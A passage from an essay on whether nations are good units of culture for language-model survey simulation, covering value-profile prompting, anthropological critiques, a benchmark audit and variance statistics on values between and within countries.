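For every unit in the table, the model is given only a label and has to infer what people with that label believe. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos et al., 2026) gives the model the beliefs directly. For example, it simulates Moldova as follows.

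1. They sampled real Moldovan respondents from the World Values Survey.
2. They took each person's answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and turned every answer into a sentence beginning with "You". Another language model had written these sentences.
3. They gave the ten sentences to the model as a persona prompt, asked it a different survey question, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer.
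4. They averaged these probabilities over all the sampled people to get a prediction for Moldova.

They compared this with three simpler prompts: a typical human, a typical person from the country, and a person with stated traits such as age, gender and education. The test covered 12 models, 35 survey questions and ten countries. Nine lie on the outer edge of the cultural map, where imitating people should be hardest for models, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. The error is the gap between the predicted and actual national averages, as a percentage of the answer scale's length.

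| Prompt | All ten countries | United Kingdom | Iceland | Ghana | Jordan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical human | 16.4 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Country | 15.4 | 11.7 | 15.7 | 17.4 | 17.0 |
| Demographic traits | 13.8 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 16.7 |
| Value profile | 10.8 | 8.6 | 9.7 | 12.1 | 12.5 |

On a four-point question, the average error fell from about 0.46 points with the country prompt to 0.32 with value profiles. The country prompt made predictions for Iceland worse, much as it did for Finland in Tao and colleagues' study. Demographic traits helped on average but made almost no difference in Ghana and Jordan, which weakens the case for improving on the country by adding finer demographic labels. Telling a model that someone is a 60-year-old Ghanaian woman with a primary education helps only if the model has learned something about what such women tend to think.

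Removing nationality from the prompt made the demographic personas perform much worse but the value profiles only modestly worse. Abels and colleagues infer that the values already contain much of the information in the country's name.

The comparison is uneven, however, because a value profile contains ten of a respondent's real answers, while the country prompt contains only a name. Some of the test questions are also similar to the ten in the profile. For example, the profile includes a question about how important God is in the respondent's life, and the test set includes one about how important religion is. But the improvement extends to most of the 35 questions, so this similarity is unlikely to explain all of it.

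The method still relies on countries, since Abels and colleagues drew their respondents from national samples and scored the results against national averages. The same value could also matter differently from place to place. Including a person's score on post-materialism improved the predictions for Japan and Sweden but worsened them for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

Value profiles do preserve something that separate national averages lose, which is the combination of answers that one person gave. A devout person who accepts abortion stays devout and accepting in the prompt. But the simulated answers still varied much less than real ones, so Abels and colleagues added a correction. If the model gives answer *k*, with scale value *r*ₖ, a probability *p*ₖ, the corrected probability is

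*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/*T*) × exp(*β* *r*ₖ)

A temperature *T* above 1 flattens the distribution. This tends to pull the average towards the middle of the scale, so *β* tilts the distribution until the average returns to its original value. Suppose a model gives the four answers to a question probabilities of 2, 8, 75 and 15 percent, for an average of 3.03. With *T* = 2 they become 8, 17, 52 and 23 percent, and the average drops to 2.89. Tilting changes them to 6, 14, 52 and 28 percent, which restores the average of 3.03 with about twice the original variance.

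Abels and colleagues chose the temperature for each question using only the other questions, to check that the correction would carry over to new ones. The corrected distributions were much closer to the human ones. But the correction works on one question at a time, so it can't fix predictions that assign unusual opinions to the wrong people. They also say that good predictions for a population don't imply good predictions for individuals.

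### Does a smaller group repeat the mistake?

Critics can object that finer labels have the same problem as national ones. "Javanese" and "Indonesian Muslim" each still average over tens of millions of people, and assuming that everyone in such a group shares a culture seems as wrong as assuming that all Indonesians do. Hershcovich and colleagues describe a continuum from treating each individual separately, which may threaten privacy, to treating all Spanish speakers as one group. They see a trade-off between generalising and adapting, and don't identify a natural stopping point.

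Whether splitting a group helps depends on how answers are distributed across the subgroups. Suppose the hypothetical country A, where half the people rate the importance of God at 1 and half at 10, has two equally large provinces. If everyone who answers 10 lives in the south, the provincial averages are 1 and 10, which match every resident's answer. If half the people in each province answer 1 and half answer 10, both provincial averages are 5.5, which is as misleading as the national average.

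Defenders of smaller groups can reply that survey data can test how well each grouping predicts people's answers. The test has to use people whose answers didn't go into the group averages, because splitting a sample never increases the average squared error for the people already in it. Giving every respondent their own group would fit the sample perfectly but predict nothing about anyone else.

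Defenders also don't need one unit for every purpose. Region may be the right unit for questions about tofu pudding, and religion for questions about alcohol. Bagheri Nezhad treats such proxies as showing only part of how a community lives, and Adilazuarda and colleagues ask researchers to state which proxies their datasets represent. On this view, the mistake is treating any proxy, whether a country or a village, as the whole culture.

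Finer groups quickly end up with too few respondents for precise estimates, though. Four regions, three religions and three generations make 36 combinations. Spread evenly, a national sample of 1,500 would put about 42 people in each, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. Real groups differ in size, so the smallest would have far fewer people.

The reply is also weaker for prompts than for measurement, because a model can stereotype a small group as easily as a large one, and can even stereotype a person from a single opinion. When Abels and colleagues had a model write the sentences for their value profiles, the prediction error was significantly higher unless they told it to guard against broader associations, such as assuming that someone who opposes homosexuality is conservative about everything else. Even if a survey shows that a smaller group shares an outlook, a developer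 would still have to check what the model does with the group's name.

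## The case against any fixed unit and against surveys as the measure

Many anthropologists would say that replacing the nation with a smaller group repeats the mistake, however small the group. In their view, culture is what people do in particular settings, how they interpret it and what they argue about. A Javanese woman might speak one way at the office and another at a village funeral, and she might disagree with her sister about how the funeral should go. A list of groups can't capture this variation, because the same person moves between settings and the people in each setting disagree.

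The position combines two independent claims. The first is that no group, from a nation to a village, has a single culture with clear boundaries. The second is that even if a group did have one, a questionnaire would miss most of it.

### Nations and tribes as products of history

The anthropologists Gupta and Ferguson (1992), in *Beyond "Culture"*, made the case against nations that critics of language model benchmarks now cite. They begin with the ordinary world map, on which every country is a separate patch of colour. People learn to read each patch as a society with its own culture, so a tourist goes to India to see "Indian culture". Gupta and Ferguson see four problems with this habit:

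- Some people live on a border or keep crossing it. Farm workers who spend half of each year in Mexico and half in the United States have no obvious place on the map.
- People who live side by side differ. Talk of "subcultures" and "multiculturalism" admits this, but still treats each culture as a separate thing within a national frame.
- Colonial rule produced mixed cultures, and it is unclear which country they belong to.
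- Places have always been connected, usually on unequal terms. What makes a group distinctive may therefore come from its dealings with other groups.

Gupta and Ferguson consider the last problem the most important, and illustrate it with the !Kung, a San-speaking people of the Kalahari desert. Marjorie Shostak's *Nisa* (1981), a widely admired life history of a !Kung woman, presented them as one of the last traditional hunter-gatherer societies, with little outside contact before the 1920s. Gupta and Ferguson prefer Wilmsen's 1989 account, in which he argued that San speakers had dealt with their neighbours as far back as the evidence goes, had often kept cattle, and had become an underclass in a wider regional economy. The label "Bushman" or "San" was barely half a century old, and came from the way colonial rule sorted people into tribes.

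If Wilmsen is right, a researcher who replaces "Botswana" with "San" in a prompt has only swapped one product of political history for another. Gupta and Ferguson make the point more generally. They think the idea that the Nuer, an African people, belong in "Nuerland" has the same flaw as the idea that France is simply where the French live.

However, a culture with political origins can still be real. Gupta and Ferguson themselves say that states help make the link between a people and a place seem natural, which is close to what defenders of the country as a unit say about shared schools and media. Botswana's ethnolinguistic groups, for example, all clustered together in van Pinxteren's study. We therefore can't tell from a category's history whether it predicts people's answers today, but that history does undermine the assumption that ethnic groups are more natural units than countries.

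Gupta and Ferguson also argue from cases, so they can't say how common the problem is. They suggest that the borderland is a better picture of normal modern life than the settled nation. That picture may fit Balsall Heath, the mixed neighbourhood in Birmingham they describe, better than a rural district where few people arrive or leave. They acknowledge that they have no "detailed blueprint" for replacing the old concepts.

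### Writing against culture

The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod criticized the concept of culture itself. She began working with the Awlad 'Ali Bedouin of Egypt's Western Desert in 1978 (Sheedy, 2023, *Lila Abu-Lughod*). She published her chapter *Writing Against Culture* in 1991 and later revised it for a Spanish translation, *Escribir contra la cultura* (Abu-Lughod, 2012).

She calls culture "the essential tool for making other". Anthropology developed mainly as the study of non-Western people by Westerners, who explained how those people differed by describing their cultures. Such descriptions tend to present a group as coherent, unchanging and separate from everyone else. This makes the difference between "them" and "us" look obvious, and in her view, separating groups this way usually means ranking them too.

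Abu-Lughod grants that culture was an improvement on race, the idea it replaced. People learn a culture and can change it, and there can be many cultures without a simple division into civilised and barbarian. But she thinks the word can still make differences seem fixed, much as race did. The problem is clearest for people she calls "halfies", whose identity is mixed because of migration, education abroad or parentage. A halfie who studies her father's community is not clearly an insider or an outsider.

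Her strongest evidence comes from her fieldwork. The Bedouin she knew talked about relationships in two contradictory ways. One stressed honour and modesty, while the other, which they used in poetry, expressed vulnerability and attachment. The same people used both, depending on the setting.

She found something similar when people talked about death. They might explain a single accidental death by stupidity, a relative's actions, the evil eye, fate or God's will. The two main ways of speaking about death were an Islamic one about God's will, associated with men, and the ritual lament, associated with women. She argues that this contrast helped to justify men's power.

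A researcher who separated men from women could detect the difference over death, but dividing the respondents into groups would not separate honour from poetry, because each person uses both.

Abu-Lughod suggests three ways to write against culture. Anthropologists can study what people say and do without assuming it all fits together. They can trace a community's connections to other places, though she warns against simply widening the focus from a culture to a nation. They can also write "ethnographies of the particular", which describe the lives of specific people instead of generalising about "the Bedouin".

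The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology records that other anthropologists objected that their discipline had never held the crude idea that critics attacked. That may be a fair defence of anthropology, but it hardly defends language model research, where a prompt often contains nothing about a culture except a country's name.

Brumann made a more useful reply in *Writing for Culture* (1999). He would keep "culture" as a convenient word for the clusters of shared concepts, emotions and practices that arise when people interact regularly, as long as anthropologists make clear that it doesn't mean ethnicity or identity. On this definition, researchers have to find out where the clusters lie, and a nation could turn out to be one. Abu-Lughod's evidence is compatible with this definition, because people who contradict themselves in the same two ways, and know which way suits which occasion, share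 a good deal.

### An audit of 20 benchmarks

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, apply this criticism to the tests that researchers use on language models. They picked 20 benchmarks by hand and read them closely, without claiming that the sample is representative. They first sorted them by how each one frames culture:

- **Knowledge:** facts that a model should recall, such as foods and holidays.
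- **Preference:** shared attitudes, usually taken from surveys or pooled ratings.
- **Dynamics:** something people perform in context, through conversation, stories and emotion.
- **Bias:** a set of stereotypes that a model should avoid repeating.

Most of the prominent benchmarks rely on knowledge or preference, whereas anthropologists mostly use "culture" to mean something like dynamics. AlKhamissi and colleagues marked each benchmark for six faults. The last column counts the marks in their table.

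| Fault | What the benchmark does | Rows marked, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Draws on sites such as Reddit or Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban | 20 |
| Nation-state as proxy | Treats national borders as cultural borders | 6 |
| Annotators as representatives | Lets a few raters stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Reduces moral judgement to a scale or a yes-or-no choice | 7 |
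| Assumed consensus | Takes pooled judgements, such as a majority vote, as the correct answer | 6 |
| Lack of context | Leaves out history, tone and power | 4 |

The six benchmarks flagged for using nation-states as a proxy for culture are BLEnD, CDEval, CulturalAtlas, LLM-GLOBE, SeaExam and X-FACTR, but they don't all make the same mistake. SeaExam puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label, which is even coarser than using countries, and LLM-GLOBE treats the Arabic language as "Middle Eastern culture".

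Two oddities make the counts less reliable. The table is titled as covering 20 benchmarks but has 21 rows. NormAd is not marked as having the nation-state fault, even though AlKhamissi and colleagues describe it as a test of etiquette across 75 countries. They define the fault as using nationality as the main cultural framework, so NormAd seems to belong with the other six. Both oddities were already in the version that AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) circulated in October 2025, before publication.

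The text and the table also disagree in places. The text criticises LLM-GLOBE for relying on a few annotators, and BBQ and CASA for leaving out context, but the table marks none of them for the fault described. Even without these discrepancies, six out of 21 would be a poor guide to how common the nation-state fault is, because the sample includes tests of stereotyping, such as BBQ, where there was little reason to sort people by country.

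AlKhamissi and colleagues make six recommendations:

- Social scientists should help lead every stage of the work, from defining the problem to evaluating the model.
- The nation should be "one layer among many", next to transnational, diasporic and local affiliations.
- Annotators should be able to tell stories, express doubt and dissent.
- The communities concerned should help to choose the categories and decide what counts as success.
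- Datasets should record where people disagree.
- Researchers should use all four framings of culture together.

On the nation, they suggest comparing how people use ideas such as freedom, kinship or authority in legal, religious, activist and everyday talk. They also see some progress in BLEnD, which compares groups within countries as well as between them, and in JiraiBench, which looks at how meanings change in diasporic communities.

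AlKhamissi and colleagues' advice about the nation is milder than the theory behind it. If Gupta and Ferguson are right, adding diasporic and local layers to the national one gives a researcher three doubtful units instead of one. AlKhamissi and colleagues would still use the nation for regulation and some comparisons. In practice, this puts them close to the people who want cross-cutting groups, except that they would have communities help choose the groups.

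### Stereotypes mined from text

Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) give a broader count in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They read 57 papers on culture and language technology from 2022 to 2024, and 36 percent used nationality to mark cultural boundaries. As limitations, 28 percent of the papers listed a proxy too coarse to capture variation within groups, and 12 percent listed data that could not reflect cultural change.

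Zhou and colleagues think the same admissions recur because the field has no theory of culture. They propose one from sociocultural linguistics, which studies how people use language to place themselves and others socially. The first wave of sociolinguists sorted speakers by class or gender. A second wave studied local networks and the categories that mattered in them, and a third treated identity as something people perform, partly through how they talk. Zhou and colleagues compare today's complaints about nationality to those that ended the first wave.

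They take five principles from Bucholtz and Hall (2005):

- **Emergence:** identity arises in interaction, so one person can take several cultural roles.
- **Positionality:** people have identities at several levels, from nationality down to a role in a single conversation.
- **Indexicality:** people come to associate ways of speaking or acting with social meanings.
- **Relationality:** an identity gets its meaning from its relation to other identities.
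- **Partialness:** any account of an identity is incomplete and depends on who gives it.

One example is an exchange that Mendoza-Denton recorded between two Latina high school students from rival gangs. One asks in Spanish what the other is looking at. The other answers in English that her rival's Spanish isn't good enough to use on her. They are fighting over who can claim to be Mexican, yet both treat Spanish as the mark of being Mexican. A survey could measure how proud each girl is of her background, but it would miss this use of Spanish.

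Zhou and colleagues then use indexicality in a case study of datasets that other researchers built by searching the web for cultural facts. These datasets consist of statements that a certain belief is widely accepted in a certain group. The word "pop" for a fizzy drink is an example of indexicality. Someone who uses it is probably from the American Midwest, so the word is evidence of where they come from. Once people notice this, they start to remark that Midwesterners say "pop", which is a belief about Midwesterners.

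Zhou and colleagues conclude that datasets built by searching for discussions of culture can capture only stereotypes, meaning the beliefs of whoever wrote the text. The datasets leave out habits that nobody comments on, and they can preserve outdated beliefs. For example, Pittsburgh's reputation for being unpretentious goes back to its industrial, immigrant working class, but many people there now work in hospitals and universities.

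Calling claims "only stereotypes" in this sense doesn't mean they are false. Midwesterners may well say "pop", and asking them could confirm it in a way that text about them can't. The case study therefore counts against mining the web more than against surveys, in which people at least answer for themselves. It is also a problem for cultural prompting, because a model that answers as a Russian has to rely partly on what people have written about Russians. This may be one reason Durmus and colleagues' model exaggerated Russian disapproval of sex outside marriage.

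### Localization as a smaller goal

Zhou and colleagues think that culturally competent systems are a long way off, but that much current work doesn't need them. For example, a shopping agent shouldn't buy food that breaks a user's religious dietary laws, and an image generator should draw the local currency. They call this localization, the software industry's word for adapting a product to its users. Software companies were translating their menus and buttons long before machine translation worked well.

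A developer who localises a product has to specify what it does, who will use it and how it should behave. For a health chatbot, users' medical knowledge may matter more than their nationality. The right behaviour also depends on the product. A recipe app can helpfully suggest local ingredients, while a health app might stereotype or stigmatise patients by adapting its advice to their supposed culture.

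Localization still needs groups, but the task determines which ones. Currency depends on the country and dietary law on religion. Developers who offer one "Spanish" version of a website have chosen whose Spanish to support, and Zhou and colleagues would rather they made such choices openly. Defenders of smaller groups also choose different units for different questions, although Zhou and colleagues would not call the result a measure of culture.

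### What a fixed question leaves out

The objection to surveys would stand even if everyone agreed on which groups to use. A fixed question works best for attitudes that people are willing to tell a stranger and can place on a scale. AlKhamissi and colleagues draw on anthropologists of morality to argue that moral life depends on the situation and the story around it, and that a rating leaves out both.

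Surveys can ask about practice as well as attitudes. A question about how often people attend religious services is one example, but the answer is still a self-report, and it doesn't include what people do there, whom they sit with or why they go.

Context is a harder problem because more data won't solve it. Suppose everyone in a community, asked on a scale from 1 to 10 whether people should hide their feelings, would answer 9 to an interviewer but 3 among close friends. A survey of 1,500 people would show an average of 9 and no disagreement. Surveying another 10,000 would produce the same result, and so would dividing the respondents by age, region or religion. Smaller groups can sometimes separate people who disagree, as in the hypothetical country A, but here each person's answer varies with the context.

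People can also give the same answer and mean different things. One person who wants more respect for authority may be thinking of the police and another of parents. Survey researchers can check part of this by testing for measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing in each group. But that test compares groups, so it wouldn't reveal whether one person means different things in different settings.

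The objection that surveys assume consensus is weaker, because individual responses show the disagreement within each country until researchers summarise them. Surveys do miss how people handle that disagreement, such as which arguments they use and who gives way.

These gaps matter because people use language models in particular situations. Someone who asks about arranged marriage might be deciding whether to accept one, preparing to argue with a parent or writing a novel. A model could match the national average on every survey question about marriage and still answer badly in all three cases.

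### What the critics could measure instead

Defenders of surveys can reply that the alternatives are often worse at representing people. The two most common faults in the audit are platform bias and reliance on a few annotators, and a national survey is designed to avoid both. It can reach people who never post online or speak to an anthropologist. AlKhamissi and colleagues concede that surveys allow comparison at scale "across populations and across models", though with a loss of nuance.

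Surveys can also be repeated, so researchers can use them to detect change, which a single period of fieldwork can't do. Abu-Lughod's account of Bedouin poetry is good evidence that people can hold two conflicting outlooks, but it can't show how common this is among Egyptians or whether it is becoming rarer.

AlKhamissi and colleagues don't build the kind of test they recommend, but their advice suggests roughly how it would go:

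1. Members of a community help to write scenarios, including who is present and what is in dispute.
2. The model works through each scenario in an open-ended conversation, without a list of options.
3. People from the community judge its behaviour and explain their judgements in writing.
4. The researchers report where the judges disagreed and why.

This would be expensive, because testing one model in one community with 50 scenarios and 20 judges per scenario would require 1,000 written explanations. Covering the 107 countries and territories on Tao and colleagues' map would require 107,000, even if each one were treated as a single community. Tao and colleagues needed no new human answers, and they can repeat their test on a new model at almost no cost.

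Using a language model as the judge would be much cheaper, but AlKhamissi and colleagues warn that models acting as cultural judges make the problem of representation worse unless someone checks them against outside evidence. Human judges raise the same problem if researchers recruit whoever is easy to find. SEACrowd, a data project with more than 400 Southeast Asian contributors, suggests that researchers can collaborate with communities on a large scale, but its volunteers are not a representative sample of Southeast Asia.

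Zhou and colleagues suggest studying online comment threads, where people enforce and challenge norms in public and others vote on what they write. This would scale well and preserve some of the dispute, but it would bring back platform bias.

Tests of localized products are the most practical option. A developer could run 500 shopping requests, count how many purchases break a user's dietary laws, and repeat the test for each new model. However, the result can't be compared with a score for a health chatbot. The surveys were meant to measure whose opinions a model reflects in general, and neither score does that.

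Survey researchers could test the critics' strongest claim by putting the same questions to the same people in several settings, such as with an interviewer, alone on a phone and in a group of friends. If answers varied as much between settings as between countries, no choice of groups would make the usual benchmarks reliable. Smaller differences would suggest that the problem is limited to certain subjects, perhaps including honour and family.

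## How much human values differ between countries and within them

Survey data alone can show how closely people's values follow their country. For example, the average of Kenyans' answers is a good target for a language model only if Kenyans disagree with each other much less than people worldwide do.

### The between-country share

Researchers usually summarise how much values differ between and within countries with one number, the share of variance that lies between countries. Variance is the average squared distance of answers from their mean. It is the sum of a between-country part, which measures how far national averages are from the overall average, and a within-country part, which measures how far individual answers are from their own country's average.

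between-country share = between-country variance / (between-country variance + within-country variance)

The between-country share of variance equals the variance explained (R²) when researchers predict each person's answer from country alone. It is 0 percent if every country has the same average, and 100 percent if countries differ but everyone within a country gives the same answer.

Suppose two equally large countries average 4 and 6 on some question, and the answers in each have a standard deviation of 2. The overall average is 5 and each national average is 1 away from it, so the between-country variance is 1² = 1. The within-country variance is 2² = 4. Country therefore accounts for 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the total variance.

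Even with a gap of 2 points, the two populations overlap a lot. If the answers follow a normal distribution, a random person from the lower country scores higher than a random person from the higher one about 24 percent of the time. Knowing a person's country also doesn't help much in guessing their answer. Guessing 5 for everybody gives a typical (root-mean-square) error of 2.24 points, and guessing the national average instead only reduces it to 2.

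The between-country share also depends on which countries are in the sample. Adding a third country of the same size and spread, with an average of 8, would double the share to 40 percent, even though values in the first two stayed the same. Measurement error lowers the share. If error made up half of the within-country variance in the original example, the true share would be 1 / (1 + 2), or 33 percent, rather than 20 percent.

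### What people agree on everywhere

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared countries in three datasets that measure values in different ways:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples totalling 42,359 people in 19 European countries
- the World Values Survey, with representative samples totalling 84,887 people in 62 countries

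One study used the intraclass correlation to estimate how much of the variation in values lies between countries. It found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values varied in a way that made them good candidates for measuring culture as a shared system of meaning.

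Fischer and Schwartz also checked two ways surveys could hide real national differences, and found that neither explained the results. People may rate themselves against those around them, so that a fairly conformist person in a very conformist country calls herself independent. People in some countries may also favour certain parts of the answer scale whatever the question.

This evidence counts against treating countries as sharply different cultures, but it gives little support for using smaller groups instead. If nearly everyone values autonomy, religions and generations won't differ much over it either. People who share abstract priorities may also disagree about particular cases. For example, two people who both put family first can disagree about divorce. The ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map include some of these more specific attitudes, so countries could well differ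 more on them.

### Occupation, class and the 80 percent

About 80 percent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries, according to a much-quoted figure from Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*. They pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's framework or a compatible one and put the scores on four of Hofstede's dimensions on a common scale. Differences between 32 countries and regions accounted for 16 to 21 percent of the variance, depending on the dimension.

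They also grouped the same data by occupation, education, generation, age and gender. Occupation, in seven categories such as clerk, top manager and student, explained about half of the variance in power distance and more of the variance in individualism than country did. Country explained more of the variance in masculinity, at 18.5 percent compared with 12.8 percent for occupation. Education and generation explained nearly as much as country on some dimensions, while age and gender explained very little.

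Taras and colleagues conclude that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes than of countries. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away.

The 80 percent, however, measures differences between samples from the same country, not between individuals. Each data point in the analysis is the average of a whole sample, such as a class of students or a group of managers, so the figure leaves out disagreement within each sample. Country seems to account for an even smaller share of the variation in individual answers. Taras and colleagues report that Hofstede put this share at 4.2 percent in his own survey, and that Gerhart and Fang (2005) found 1 to 7 percent when they reanalysed his data.

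Averaging usually makes country look more important, as it did with the towns and regions that Akaliyski and colleagues studied. The effect was smaller here, probably because averaging over a sample of managers preserves the differences between occupations, which cancel out in a region that contains people of every occupation. The samples were also young and well educated, with an average age of 28.9 and 14.1 years of schooling, so the results may not reflect how much occupation matters in a whole population.

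Some apparent alternatives to grouping people by country are themselves based on features of countries. Economic freedom and long-term unemployment each accounted for close to half of the variance in power distance. Taras and colleagues treat this as evidence against using countries as a proxy for culture. But everyone in a country at a given time has the same economic freedom score, so grouping people by that score just puts countries into a few larger groups, which can't explain more variance than the countries themselves.

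The indicators could outperform country here only because the two weren't compared on equal terms. The indicators changed over time, and Taras and colleagues had merged some countries, including all the Arab ones, into single regions. Samples with missing information may also have contributed. The result does suggest that rich and poor countries, or free and unfree ones, differ in their values. That would support grouping countries together, but not splitting them up.

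Occupation and class are better evidence for groups that cut across countries, because they vary inside every country. Taras and colleagues also found that four groups best fitted the data on individualism, and that these groups followed both personal and national wealth. The other dimensions needed seven or eight groups, still far fewer than the number of countries.

### Ethnic groups account for less than countries

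In *Culture, Ethnicity and Diversity* (2015), the economists Desmet, Ortuño-Ortín and Wacziarg used individual survey answers to test ethnicity, one of the most popular alternatives to country as a proxy for culture. The answers came from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study, and were collected in 76 countries between 1981 and 2008.

Defining the ethnic groups took some judgement. In Zambia, the survey classified 99.47 percent of respondents as "Black", although they spoke 18 languages, so Desmet and colleagues defined the groups by language. They used the survey's racial categories in Venezuela, where every respondent reported speaking Castilian.

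Their measure starts from the chance that two random people in a country answer a question differently. If *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the shares of people giving each answer, that chance is

*CF* = 1 − (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …)

They call this cultural fractionalization. They then calculate the same chance for two people from the same ethnic group, average it over the groups in proportion to their size, and call the result *CF*ᵂ. The share of disagreement that lies between groups is

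*F*ₛₜ = (*CF* − *CF*ᵂ) / *CF*

Suppose a country has two equally large ethnic groups, and 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other say that most people can be trusted. The country as a whole is split evenly, so *CF* is 0.5. Within each group, *CF* is 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. *F*ₛₜ is then (0.5 − 0.48) / 0.5, or 4 percent, even though the groups are 20 percentage points apart.

Desmet and colleagues found that differences between ethnic groups accounted for an average of 1.2 percent of the disagreement within a country. Differences between countries accounted for 7.4 percent of the disagreement among people in all the countries combined. If two groups of equal size split evenly overall on a yes-or-no question, these shares correspond to gaps of about 11 and 27 percentage points between the groups' "yes" rates. India had the highest ethnic share of any country, but it was still below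 7.4 percent.

Ethnicity still predicted some answers. It had a statistically significant effect on 43 percent of questions after controlling for age, sex, education and income, when chance would produce about 5 percent. This share was 62 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and 17 percent in Latin America. But the effects were small. The four controls explained 2.7 percent of the variance in answers to a typical question, and adding ethnicity raised this to 4.1 percent.

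These numbers make it less likely that a few demographic labels will do better than a country's name. Age, sex, education and income look weak here, while occupation and class looked strong in the 558 studies. The difference must be partly because those studies supplied averages, which remove most of the disagreement between individuals. The two analyses also used different questions, and Desmet and colleagues did not include occupation.

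| Source of the estimate | What was compared | Share between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Hofstede, as Taras and colleagues report | Individual answers | 4.2% |
| Gerhart and Fang, as Taras and colleagues report | Individual answers | 1–7% |
| Desmet and colleagues | Individual answers | 7.4% |
| Taras and colleagues | Sample averages | 16–21% |

Ethnic diversity was also almost uncorrelated (−0.03) with how much people in a country disagree. *Diverse countries, diverse cultures* (2017), a summary by the American Economic Association, contrasts Egypt, which has many ethnic groups but fairly uniform values, with Germany, which has fewer ethnic groups but more varied values. Even in Jordan, which had the least disagreement of the 76 countries, two random people would answer a random question differently 43 percent of the time. In Zambia, which had the most, they would do so 60 percent of the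 time.

Differences in values between ethnic groups can have large consequences even if they account for only a small share of a country's total disagreement. Civil conflict was more likely in countries where ethnic groups differed more in their values, while total disagreement had only a weak effect. The version Desmet and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* (2017) kept the main conclusions. This suggests that an 11-point gap between ethnic groups could matter a great deal when a language model answers a question those groups are fighting over.

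### Countries as mixtures of shared subcultures

All these calculations begin with groups that researchers chose in advance. Another approach is to sort people by their answers first and then look at their countries. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013) did this for respondents from 33 European countries in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*. They used latent class analysis, a method for identifying a small number of hidden types of people whose typical patterns of answers best account for the data.

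They found six classes of people that spanned Europe. The classes differed in how they ranked the values and in how strongly they preferred some values to others. On this view, each country is a mixture of classes that are also found elsewhere, and countries differ in the proportions. The political scientists Blaydes and Grimmer (2019) proposed a similar model for the whole world, in which each country is a mixture of subcultures that cross its borders.

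A simple example with two types of people shows how such a mixture can produce national differences. Suppose traditionalists everywhere rate the acceptability of divorce at 2 out of 10, and liberals everywhere rate it at 8. Of two equally large countries, X is 70 percent traditionalist and Y is 30 percent traditionalist, with liberals making up the rest. Their average ratings are 3.8 and 6.2, but nobody in either country holds a view near the average, and traditionalists in X agree completely with traditionalists in Y. Type accounts for all of the variance in individual ratings, while country accounts for 16 percent.

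The comparison favours the types, because the researcher defined them by people's answers. A developer usually knows what country a user is in, but can't know the user's type without asking about their values. Latent class analysis can also divide people into types even when their values vary continuously. So the six classes may be a convenient way to describe Europeans without being subcultures that anyone would recognise.

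### Why both camps can cite the same data

National averages can be very reliable even when differences between countries account for a small share of the variance. If a survey interviewed 1,500 people in each country in the first example, where country accounted for 20 percent of the variance, the standard error of the gap between the two averages would be about 0.07 points. The real gap of 2 points is more than 25 times as large, so the survey would essentially never rank the two countries in the wrong order.

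The result is similar if country explains only 4.2 percent of the variance in answers, Hofstede's figure. With the same spread of answers, the gap between the two countries' averages shrinks to 0.84 points, and a random person from the lower-scoring country scores higher than a random person from the other country 38 percent of the time. But the gap is still more than 11 times its standard error, so another survey would almost certainly rank the two countries the same way.

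This is how Akaliyski and colleagues can find clear national clusters in the kind of data that others cite to show that countries are poor proxies for culture. National averages are less useful for predicting an individual's behaviour. In *A 48-Society Study of Collectivism and Individualism*, business professionals' own values explained more of the variance in their ethical behaviour than their society's values did.

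Although country explains a small share of the differences between people's values, another grouping might explain even less. If country explains 7 percent and ethnicity explains 1 percent, replacing country with ethnicity makes predictions worse. Critics of using country as a proxy need a grouping that explains more of the differences, or one that explains differences country misses.

Combining country with other traits might work better than using country alone, but it is unclear whether those traits have the same effect everywhere. Survey researchers disagree about this, as Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) describe in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*. Miles and Yeh (2022) found that the effects of demographic traits on values vary considerably between countries, while Vilar, Liu and Gouveia (2020) found that culture barely changes the effects of age and gender. If Miles and Yeh are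 right, a label such as "university graduate" is of little use for predicting values unless the model is also given the country.

### Whether a question measures the same thing everywhere

Every figure so far assumes that people in different countries who give different answers really hold different values. They might instead have understood the question differently. To rule this out, survey researchers test for measurement invariance. They treat each answer as the result of an underlying value that they can't observe directly:

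answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when the underlying value changes by one unit. The intercept is the answer expected from someone whose underlying value is zero. There are three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

1. **Configural invariance:** the same questions belong together in every group. If signing a petition reflects self-expression in one country and mostly reflects how safe it is to sign in another, this fails.
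2. **Metric invariance:** the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how a value relates to something else, such as age.
3. **Scalar invariance:** the intercepts are equal too. Researchers need this to compare averages.

Unequal intercepts can make a difference in wording look like a cultural difference. If the translation raises every answer by 1 point in the country averaging 6, the real gap is 1 point instead of 2, and country's true share of the variance is about 6 percent instead of 20. A translation could also hide a real difference by shifting answers the other way.

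According to Wightman and colleagues, Alemán and Woods (2016) warn that the value scales built from the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If so, the scales fail at the first level of invariance, before the question of comparing averages arises. The distance between Finland and Jordan on the cultural map would be hard to interpret, because the same ten questions might not form the same two axes in both countries.

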